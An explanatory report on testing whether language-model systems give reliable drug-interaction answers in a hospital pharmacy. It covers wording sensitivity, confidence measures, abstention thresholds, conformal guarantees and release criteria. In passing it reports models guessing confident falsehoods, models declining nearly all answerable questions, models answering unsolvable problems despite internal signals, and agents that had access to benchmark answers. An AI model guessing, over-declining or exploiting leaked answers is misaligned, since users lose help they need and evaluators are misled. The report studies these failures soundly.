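A difference of 4.4 points could arise if the chance of a right answer differed by 50 points between wordings on about 18% of the questions and didn't differ on the others. The questions sensitive to wording are worth finding, because a system that depends so heavily on phrasing may be reacting to a particular word. To find them, the pharmacy would have to ask each question several times in each wording, though perhaps only for the 50 whose answers flipped.

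The calculation assumes that answers to the new wordings vary from run to run as much as answers to the original. Asking every wording twice would test this, but would require grading 1,600 answers.

Neither of the two large studies included such a control. Both took a single answer per wording with sampling turned off (temperature zero), and *Same Question, Different Answers* argues that the remaining variation must come from the model. This is largely right for the downloadable models the team ran on its own computers, where the same text would nearly always have produced the same answer. The argument is weaker for the four GPT models, which the team reached through OpenAI's service, because temperature zero doesn't make commercial services fully repeatable. Some of GPT-4.1's conflicting labels might have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same.

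Turning off sampling also exaggerates the effect of small changes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 52% of the time when it samples. Without sampling, it may give that answer every time. If a trivial rewording lowers the 52% to 48%, the model without sampling switches to the wrong answer every time, and the study records a complete flip. Users of an ordinary product, which does sample, wouldn't notice the change because they would already have been getting contradictory answers to the original question. The two studies therefore show convincingly that wording can decide an answer, but not how much inconsistency it adds to what these users already get from chance.

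### Whether rigid scoring is to blame

Some researchers think the problem lies mostly in the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the answers both with traditional automatic rules and with a model grader.

Traditional scoring rules can be brittle. For multiple-choice questions, the software often compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer, which may not be the option the model would have chosen in a written reply. For free text, a rule may look for a particular phrase. If the pharmacy's scoring program searched for "yes", it would reject "That combination is safe", and an instruction that made the system less likely to begin with "yes" would seem to make it less accurate.

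On one set of science questions, the accuracy of a small model called Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions under the traditional rules. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when a model graded the answers. The model grader also made the rankings of four downloadable models far more stable, raising the average correlation between versions from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, though, a well-written program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model grader's.

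This is strong evidence that large swings in a benchmark score often come from the scoring, but weaker evidence that answers to individual questions are stable. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around the questions but not the questions themselves, so a model could do well on their test and still give a wrong answer to "warfarin + clari ok?" They also measured the standard deviation of an average score, which can stay small while individual answers change, because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong.

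In the paper's own human check, people marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. On 73% of the questions, the marks were the same for every version, which Hua and colleagues present as a sign that the instructions hardly matter. But on the other 27%, a model was right under some instructions and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. Because people did the marking, a rigid marking rule did not cause these differences.

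*Same Question, Different Answers* also avoided rigid matching. Its models answered factual questions in their own words, and at least three of four model graders had to agree on a label. For mathematics, the scoring treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Rigid matching therefore doesn't account for its results, although grading mistakes can still produce false flips. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers at random, a system that was right under all nine wordings would appear to flip on about 17% of questions. Before reporting a flip rate, the pharmacy should have a person read the answers to every question that flipped and to some that didn't.

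### Current models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind test of easy questions, provides newer evidence. It evaluated 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions, grouped into families of one original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four tries, which requires 16 correct answers.

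The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. The five best models could all solve the families at least once, so they were able to do the tasks but did not succeed every time.

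If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would pass only 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in a small number of families. This is better for users than scattered mistakes, because testers can find a weakness that recurs in the same kind of question.

The test measures more than rewording. Faisal explains that the variants may also change the objects or the layout of a picture while keeping the same logic. The headline figure of 85.8% also combines differences between variants with differences between tries. The underlying data could separate the two, since each model was asked every question several times.

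For several reasons, the result is a poor forecast of how models would perform in a pharmacy. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in a trial, so the test over-represents questions that models get wrong. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, but staff questions about drug interactions are mostly text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 57 text-only families out of 136. With so few families, even the best model's 92.4% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 96%.

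People aren't perfectly consistent either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, lower than the best models. On questions about values, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave matching answers to different wordings about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. Questions about values have no answer key, so this result is little evidence of accuracy, but it shows that current models can be more consistent than people on some questions. It is therefore fairer to compare system A with pharmacists who answer the same reworded questions than with a perfect score.

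Medicine has too little evidence of this kind, given the risks. Few of the health-care studies that Matsuoka and colleagues reviewed measured robustness, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* used clinical questions but covered only small models. For now, a hospital can learn more by asking a model each of its own questions in four different wordings than by reading the literature.

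### Making answers depend less on wording

One proposed remedy is to have the model reword the question before answering. *Same Question, Different Answers* tried this on SimpleQA and reports that six of seven models gave more correct answers, but wrong answers matter more in high-stakes use. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it attempted many questions it had previously declined. Qwen 3 8B's correct answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points, with almost no change in wrong answers.

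Taking a vote over several wordings didn't help much either. GPT-4.1's majority answer was no more accurate than its answer to the original wording on three of the four benchmarks, and only 0.1 points more accurate on SimpleQA.

A hospital can avoid much of the problem by controlling the wording. Staff could pick the two drugs from a list and fill in the patient's age, kidney function and length of treatment, and the software would put the question to the model in the same words every time. The form would also distinguish "a headache" from "headaches", because staff would have to enter how long the patient will take the paracetamol. Staff would still type questions that don't fit the form as free text, so the pharmacy would need to score those separately.

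## Measuring confidence and the decision not to answer

In the pharmacy's first test, system A gave 172 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and nothing on the screen showed which were which. To find out whether the system could flag wrong answers or decline to give them, the pharmacy needs a confidence value for every answer.

### Ways to get a confidence value

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to send a second message after each answer, asking how likely the answer is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 100. This works through any interface and takes one short request, but many models give nearly the same high number every time. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a downloadable reasoning model, 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each and had it rate every answer. The ratings for its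 different answers to one question added up to about 600% on average, although at most one of those answers could be right.

Models also express doubt in words such as "I think" or "it is likely". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked whether 13 models used such phrases consistently. For each phrase, they measured how often a model repeated the same claim when asked again. With GPT-5, the usual rate for a phrase predicted the rate for new sentences to within 11 percentage points on the same kind of task, but only to within 26 points on a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 8 and 12 points, partly because it repeated claims at nearly the same rate whichever phrase it used. A pharmacist who has learned what "probably" means in answers about antibiotics therefore can't assume it means the same in answers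 about kidney disease.

An evaluator can also estimate confidence from token probabilities. One method combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Another, called P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True". Both methods need an interface that returns token probabilities, and many commercial ones do not. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) could get enough token probabilities from only one of the commercial models they tested.

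Stated confidence is a poor substitute for these probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 30 downloadable models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135.

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs give the same verdict, the confidence is 90%. This method needs only the model's text output, but the repeated runs multiply the cost. It also requires sampling, because a deterministic system would give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

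### How semantic entropy works

Before software can count agreement among free-text answers, it has to recognise that "avoid this combination" and "these two should not be taken together" are the same advice. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this in three steps:

1. Ask the question ten times with sampling on.
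2. Have a second model check pairs of answers. If each answer implies the other, put them in the same group.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over the groups.

If all ten answers have the same meaning, the result is 0. If seven advise against the combination and three say it is safe with monitoring, the result is −0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3, or 0.61. If the answers split evenly among five meanings, it is 1.61. If no two answers were worded identically, a calculation based on exact wording would give 2.30 in all three cases, so it wouldn't distinguish harmless rephrasing from contradictory advice.

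The original version weights each group by its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that only counts answers, as above, and it worked about as well. The counting version can be used through commercial interfaces that don't provide token probabilities, but it still requires generating ten answers and comparing them with each other.

The result depends on how finely the second model distinguishes meanings. Asked when a television service began, one model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The software put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The opposite mistake, putting two different doses in one group, would be more dangerous in a pharmacy.

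Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary mistakes, such as naming one drug target in some runs and a different one in others, and they say it doesn't help with errors learned from bad training data. In the pharmacy's repeat test, a warning based on agreement could catch the 38 questions with mixed results, but if the wrong answers matched, it would miss the 12 that system A always got wrong.

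| Method | Access needed | Extra requests per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Text only | 1 | Often close to 100% for everything |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | 0 | Mixes doubt about facts with choice of words |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1 | Often close to 0% or 100% |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, with sampling | About 10 | Misses repeated errors |
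| Semantic entropy | Text only, in the counting version | About 10, plus comparisons | Misses repeated errors and depends on the grouping |

### Judging the confidence values

Researchers mostly use three measures, which can disagree about the same system.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. Average the gaps, weighting by the size of the bin. | 0 |
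| Brier score | Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Subtract the confidence, square the result and average over all answers. | 0 |
| AUROC | Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. Find the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. | 1 (0.5 is no better than chance) |

Matta and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated without providing any useful information. If system A attached "86% confident" to every answer, its calibration error on this test would be zero, because 86% of the answers are right. But these identical scores would not help the pharmacist decide which answers to check.

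Suppose system A's confidence splits the questions into a group of 160, of which it got 150 right, and a group of 40, of which it got 22 right. The table compares three ways of displaying confidence for these 200 answers.

| Confidence displayed | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% on every answer | 0 | 0.120 | 0.50 |
| 94% on 160 answers, 55% on 40 | Almost 0 | 0.096 | 0.76 |
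| 99% on 160 answers, 90% on 40 | 0.11 | 0.123 | 0.76 |

The last version has the worst calibration error and Brier score, but it is far more useful than the first because it still separates riskier answers from safer ones. Once the hospital knew that answers marked 90% were right only 55% of the time, it could also display 55% instead. This correction, called recalibration, keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't raise an AUROC of 0.5. A buyer who plans to use confidence to decide which answers to check should therefore look at AUROC first.

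The problem also occurs in real medical data. Gao and colleagues had two older downloadable models estimate from hospital records whether 660 patients had sepsis or either of two heart conditions. The token-based probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and their average AUROC over the tasks was 49.9%, no better than chance. Yet for sepsis, their calibration error was only 0.07. A conventional classifier trained on the same records was better at telling the patients apart, but its calibration error was 0.09, so a hospital choosing on calibration alone would have picked the token-based probabilities.

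Training can also improve calibration while worsening AUROC. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained further on human preferences. With the further training, calibration error, in a variant that squares the gaps before averaging, fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498.

These measures need error bars as well, and the small number of wrong answers limits their precision. The AUROC of 0.76 in the pharmacy's example has a standard error of about 0.05, because only 28 of the answers were wrong. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.85.

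### What tests of confidence have found

FermiEval, which Epstein and colleagues published in October 2025, tests models on rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about ten trillion). The model gives a range that should contain the correct power of ten with a stated probability. Across several small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only about 65% of the 99% confidence ranges contained the correct power of ten.

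Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when the request was for 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its own spread of plausible answers and leaves out the extremes. They present this as an assumption that fits the pattern, and other explanations might fit too. These models are old and were never the strongest of their generation, so the 65% is a poor estimate of how often a current model's ranges would contain the truth, though it is a reason to check them.

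Newer models are better calibrated on medical exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average calibration error at 0.060, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

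With 100 questions per specialty, part of these calibration errors is noise. A perfectly calibrated model that got 90% right, with its answers spread evenly over four bins, would show a calibration error of about 0.05 by chance. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, and both may be better calibrated than their scores suggest. The threefold difference between specialties is less likely to be noise, and it matters to a hospital because confidence figures that are accurate overall can still badly mislead one ward. The study didn't measure AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the confidence values would help a doctor choose which answers to check.

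Studies disagree about which method sorts answers best. Farquhar and colleagues tested models from 2023 on 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. In Matta and colleagues' main experiment, agreement among 16 samples reached 0.825, while stated confidence managed only 0.559. But Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, got a different result with GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions:

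| Questions | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement in meaning | Calibration error, stated number | Calibration error, agreement in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| NQ-Open | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| PopQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Asking this model how confident it was separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as repeated sampling did, though the confidence it stated was much too high. Scoring may explain part of the difference from the Qwen result. Tao and colleagues counted a declined question as zero confidence, which rewards a model that declines the right questions, whereas Matta and colleagues left declined questions out. Asking takes less computation than repeated sampling, so it is worth trying first, on one's own questions. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so a hospital considering a product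 built on either would have to run the comparison itself.

### Confidence that contradicts itself

If confidence values are probabilities, they must obey the rules of probability. Matta and colleagues tested one such rule with questions that take two steps, such as "When was the director of this film born?" A model that can answer this must be able to answer the easier version that names the director, so its confidence in the easier version should be at least as high. When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, it was lower for the easier version on 31% of the questions.

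The paper presents this as incoherence behind good calibration, but its figures support only the claim of incoherence. The best of its three methods still had a calibration error of 0.251, and stated confidence had an error of 0.778. Some of the 31% must also be noise, because an agreement rate based on 16 samples can easily be off by 12 points. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that a violation may mean only that agreement among samples is an imperfect measure of confidence. Stated confidence broke the rule on just 4.9% of questions, but only because it was close to 100% on both versions.

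The finding still matters to anyone who calculates with these numbers. A hospital could use agreement to rank answers for checking without assuming that agreement behaves like a probability. But it would need much better evidence to multiply the confidence in a diagnosis by the confidence in a dose and treat the result as the chance that both are right.

### Declining as a decision

A confidence value becomes useful when it changes what happens next. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost c points and a declined question earn 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average:

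p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so the system should answer above 50% confidence when c = 1, 80% when c = 4, 90% when c = 9, and 99% when c = 99. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces rules like this to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on recognition systems that may reject an input.

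If system A declines the 40 questions on which its confidence is low, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls to 80%. It gets 150 of the remaining 160 right, so its selective error, the share of its answers that are wrong, falls from 14% to 6.25%.

| | Answers everything | Declines 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 172 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 10 |
| Selective error | 14% | 6.25% |
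| Score at c = 1 | 144 | 140 |
| Score at c = 4 | 60 | 110 |
| Score at c = 9 | −80 | 60 |

Declining prevents 18 wrong answers and loses 22 right ones. This raises the score from 60 to 110 at c = 4 but lowers it slightly at c = 1. At c = 9, a system that answered everything would score worse than one that answered nothing. Declining breaks even at c = 22/18, or about 1.2, where the threshold equals the declined group's 55% accuracy.

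System A's selective error improved only because it declined questions it was more likely to get wrong. Declining 40 questions at random would have left the error at about 14%. With 10 errors in 160 answers, the Wilson interval for the selective error is about 3% to 11%. As with choosing among prompts, the pharmacy should pick the confidence threshold on one set of questions and measure the result on another.

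### What a refusal costs

When a system declines a question, someone usually has to look up the answer, a patient may wait, and staff who see too many refusals may turn to a general chatbot that never declines. If each refusal loses d points, the system should answer when p is greater than (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 4, setting d = 0.5 lowers the threshold from 80% to 70%.

In the pharmacy's example at c = 4, declining 40 questions gains 50 points before any penalty for refusing. Declining is therefore worthwhile as long as the penalty per refusal, d, is less than 1.25 points, which is slightly more than a right answer is worth. The pharmacy could estimate d by timing how long its staff take to answer a declined question themselves.

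A vendor can reach any selective error by having the system decline enough questions, so the figure can't be interpreted without coverage. Evaluators should also check which questions the system declined. If 15 of the 40 declined questions concern children, the system has largely stopped serving the children's ward, and neither selective error nor coverage would show this.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

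Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This makes both c and the threshold zero, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training leads to errors because it teaches a model to imitate patterns in a large body of text, and some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But developers compare models on tests that penalise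 declining, so they favour models that guess, much as an exam without negative marking favours students who fill in every blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5 mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also tested a safeguard on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 4,326 questions twice and gave an answer only if both attempts agreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would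 have had a reason to drop the safeguard.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. For example, the model might be told that a wrong answer loses 3 points and that it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A test could then check whether a model declines more often as the penalty rises, since the same model could be used for both a quiz, where guessing is acceptable, and a pharmacy, where it should be more cautious.

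The arithmetic behind this is correct, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains, because a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training without any change to public tests. OpenAI evidently did something like this with GPT-5 mini, which suggests that the incentive is real but not decisive. With a single penalty, a wrong birthday also counts the same as a fatal dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories (right, wrong and declined) are too crude to capture this difference, but consider them better than two.

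### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A more practical objection is that models may not follow the scoring rule they are given. In the *Nature* case study, the four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But as Moon points out, at thresholds of 75% and 90% all of them still scored below a system that never answers.

Moon's own experiments, from November 2026, test the effect of the stated threshold separately from the effect of the wording around it. He gave 12 versions of four small downloadable models the scoring rule with a threshold of 75%, and they declined 20% of the questions on average. When he added one line telling them to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point when the prompt included that line, and made the models decline slightly less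 when it didn't. One model contradicted itself on up to 40% of the questions, for example by declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

A model might fail to follow the rule because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To rule that out, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models responded to the supplied probability, but their decisions about their own answers barely changed.

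The models were declining almost everything, including many questions they could have answered, but an evaluator who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might have concluded that they had become careful. The pharmacy can avoid this mistake by testing at two or more penalties and checking that coverage changes in the right direction. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and were tested on short factual questions, so the leading commercial models may well follow such instructions better, as the *Nature* study suggests.

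Applying the threshold outside the model is often safer. Ordinary software compares a recalibrated confidence value with the threshold and decides whether to show the answer. When Moon did this with P(True), the models answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold and got 71% of those right. At a 90% threshold, they answered 4% and got 89% of those right. The method needs marked examples. For one model at a 75% threshold, recalibrating on 100 marked questions gave a worse score than declining every question. Using 200 gave a slightly better score than declining every question, and using 2,540 added little more.

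### Questions that nobody could answer

Declining to answer because of low confidence is different from recognising that a question cannot be answered as asked. For example, "Can this patient take ibuprofen?" has no good answer if the system knows nothing about the patient.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that models should decline to answer, including questions with missing details, false premises, outdated information or unknown answers. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In the reasoning models it examined, internal signals distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable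 ones, but the models answered anyway.

Both studies date from summer 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Newer work has concentrated on questions that do have answers, and it gives little reason to assume that the problem has gone away. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a separate program to decide which of a model's answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the program showed more answers, with a lower selective error, than a calibrated confidence filter did. The paper does not claim that this gain carries over to other datasets.

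The pharmacy could test for this by removing an important detail, such as the patient's kidney function, from 30 of its questions and counting a request for that detail as the right response. The test should also include the complete versions, because a system that always asks about kidney function would pass on the incomplete questions but waste users' time when the information is already there.

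### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn unreliable confidence into a range or a set of answers with a guaranteed success rate. They need no assumption about how good the original confidence was. Epstein and colleagues used one to repair the ranges in FermiEval:

1. Take 500 questions with known answers and have the model give a range for each.
2. Measure how far the true answer lies outside each range, using a negative number if it lies inside.
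3. Sort the 500 distances. For a 99% guarantee, take the 496th (0.99 × 501, rounded up).
4. Extend every future range by that distance at both ends.

This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 500, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 501 possible places in the sorted list. The chance that it is no larger than the 496th distance is therefore at least 496/501, or just over 99%. On 500 fresh questions, the share of ranges containing the true answer rose from about 65% to about 99%, but the ranges were wider. Since the answers are powers of ten, extending a range by two steps at each end multiplies the upper limit by 100 and divides the lower one by 100.

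For drug interactions, a conformal method would produce a set of verdicts drawn from "safe", "adjust the dose" and "avoid". A confident answer would yield one verdict, and a doubtful one would yield two or three and could go to a pharmacist. A 95% guarantee is easy to misread because it covers all the sets together. Suppose the method gives a single verdict on 160 of 200 new questions and all three verdicts on the other 40. The 40 full sets automatically contain the right verdict, so if 150 of the single verdicts are right, 190 of the 200 sets contain the truth, which meets the guarantee. But the pharmacist acts on the single verdicts, and 10 of those 160, or 6.25%, are wrong.

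The guarantee also holds only on average across kinds of question. If one question in 20 is about children and the rest are about adults, a method could reach 99% overall by succeeding on every question about adults but only 80% of those about children.

### When the questions change

The symmetry disappears if the new questions differ from the ones used for calibration. Suppose a hospital's 95% sets contain the right verdict for 98% of routine questions and 68% of unusual ones. When nine in ten questions are routine, the sets contain the right verdict 95% of the time overall. If staff learn the routine answers and ask fewer routine questions, until half of all questions are unusual, that figure drops to 83%, even though the software, the model and the "95%" label haven't changed.

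Moon's experiments show the same weakness in a simpler method. He calibrated his external threshold on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored below a system that declined every question. A threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious for the trivia questions but did no such harm, though an evaluator can't count on the shift being in that direction.

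A new ward, a new class of drugs or an update to the vendor's model could have this effect in a hospital. To detect it, the pharmacy can have someone mark a random sample of recent answers every month, including some the system was confident about. If 12 of 100 recent sets leave out the right verdict when the method's guarantee allows about 5, chance probably doesn't explain the excess, and the hospital should recalibrate on recent questions before anyone relies on the label again.

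## Deciding whether a system is reliable enough, and reporting it

When system A is allowed to decline the questions on which its confidence is lowest, it answers 160 of the pharmacy's 200 and gets 10 wrong, a selective error of 6.25%. The chief pharmacist has to decide whether ward staff may use the system. She can use statistics to estimate how far the 6.25% might be from the true error rate, but not to decide how many wrong answers her hospital should accept. She should set that limit before she sees any results, because a figure just above it is easy to excuse after months of talks with a vendor.

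### Setting the limit before the test

The pharmacist starts by writing down what the system will be used for, which is "telling nurses and junior doctors whether an adult inpatient may take two drugs together." "Answering drug questions" would be too vague to test. The specific description determines which questions belong in the test, and staff can later use it to see which questions the test didn't cover.

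Next she lists the harm each kind of error could do. If the system wrongly calls a combination safe, a patient may bleed. If it wrongly warns against a safe one, the patient may go without a useful drug for a day. *LLM4SCREENLIT* shows what can happen when evaluators ignore such differences. One model for sorting research papers reached 96.2% accuracy without finding any of the 172 relevant papers, because nearly all the papers were irrelevant. On another set, of 9,695 articles, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones. The model that scored best on a measure that treated missing a relevant paper as ten times worse than including an irrelevant one missed 5.8%. *LLM4SCREENLIT* uses ten as a default and recommends that the people who bear the consequences set the ratio.

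The limit also depends on who checks the answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability requirements should rise with a system's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

Finally, she needs to know how well the hospital does now. Suppose pharmacists on duty answer the same 200 questions with their usual reference books and get 10 wrong, or 5%. She can't compare this directly with system A's 6.25%, because the pharmacists answered every question while system A skipped the 40 it found hardest. If six of the pharmacists' ten errors were among those 40, they got only 4 of the other 160 wrong, or 2.5%.

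A hospital that asks 10,000 questions a year would get about 8,000 answers from system A. At a selective error of 5%, about 400 of them would be wrong. If the pharmacist can accept at most that many, her written rule could require the one-sided 95% upper limit on selective error to be no more than 5%. The rule could also require coverage of at least 70%, so that the system can't pass by declining almost every question.

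### Why ten errors in 160 answers is too many

System A got 10 of 160 answers wrong, an error rate of 6.25%, which is above the pharmacist's limit of 5%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 10%, which would mean about 800 wrong answers a year, twice what the pharmacist decided to accept. The test therefore does not support release. It doesn't prove that system A is unsafe either, since a true error rate of 4% would also fit the result.

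System A could have made at most three errors in 160 answers and still met the limit. The table gives the pass mark for three test sizes and the chance that a good system would pass.

| Answers marked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 17% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 32% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% | 57% |

A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass any of these tests less than 5% of the time, so all three protect patients equally well. A short test mostly harms the vendor, because a system that errs on 2% of answers would fail the shortest test 70% of the time. At 80% coverage, the pharmacy would have to ask about 420 questions, each about a different patient, to get 336 answers.

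This rule may be too strict if no pharmacist is on duty at night and nurses have to guess. Keeping out a system with an error rate of 6% may then harm more patients than admitting it. That would justify setting a different acceptable error rate for night use before the test, based on how often the nurses guess wrong. It wouldn't justify replacing the upper limit with the 6.25% after seeing the results. The hospital could also run a trial in which a pharmacist checks every answer before it reaches the ward, which would produce the marked answers needed for a larger test.

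### Measuring reliability in several ways

Selective error doesn't measure whether a system contradicts itself or fails when a database is slow. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton University group cited earlier for its comments to NIST, drew on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to build a broader set of measures for AI agents. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows the range across 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the group's results.

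| Dimension | Metrics | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost and time | Same outcome: 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool failures, changes of data format, and rewording | Rewording: 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | AUROC: 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule, and severity when a rule is broken | Both combined: 0.77 to 1.00 |

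The researchers used two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

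Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Agents handled broken tools well but remained sensitive to rewording. The latest update added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its stated confidence hardly helped identify its failures.

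These results cover two tests, one of which has 26 tasks, and one software setup for each. The tracker also records corrections that other evaluators can learn from. Some agents had access to GAIA's answers, either in a file or on websites that copy the test, until the team blocked both.

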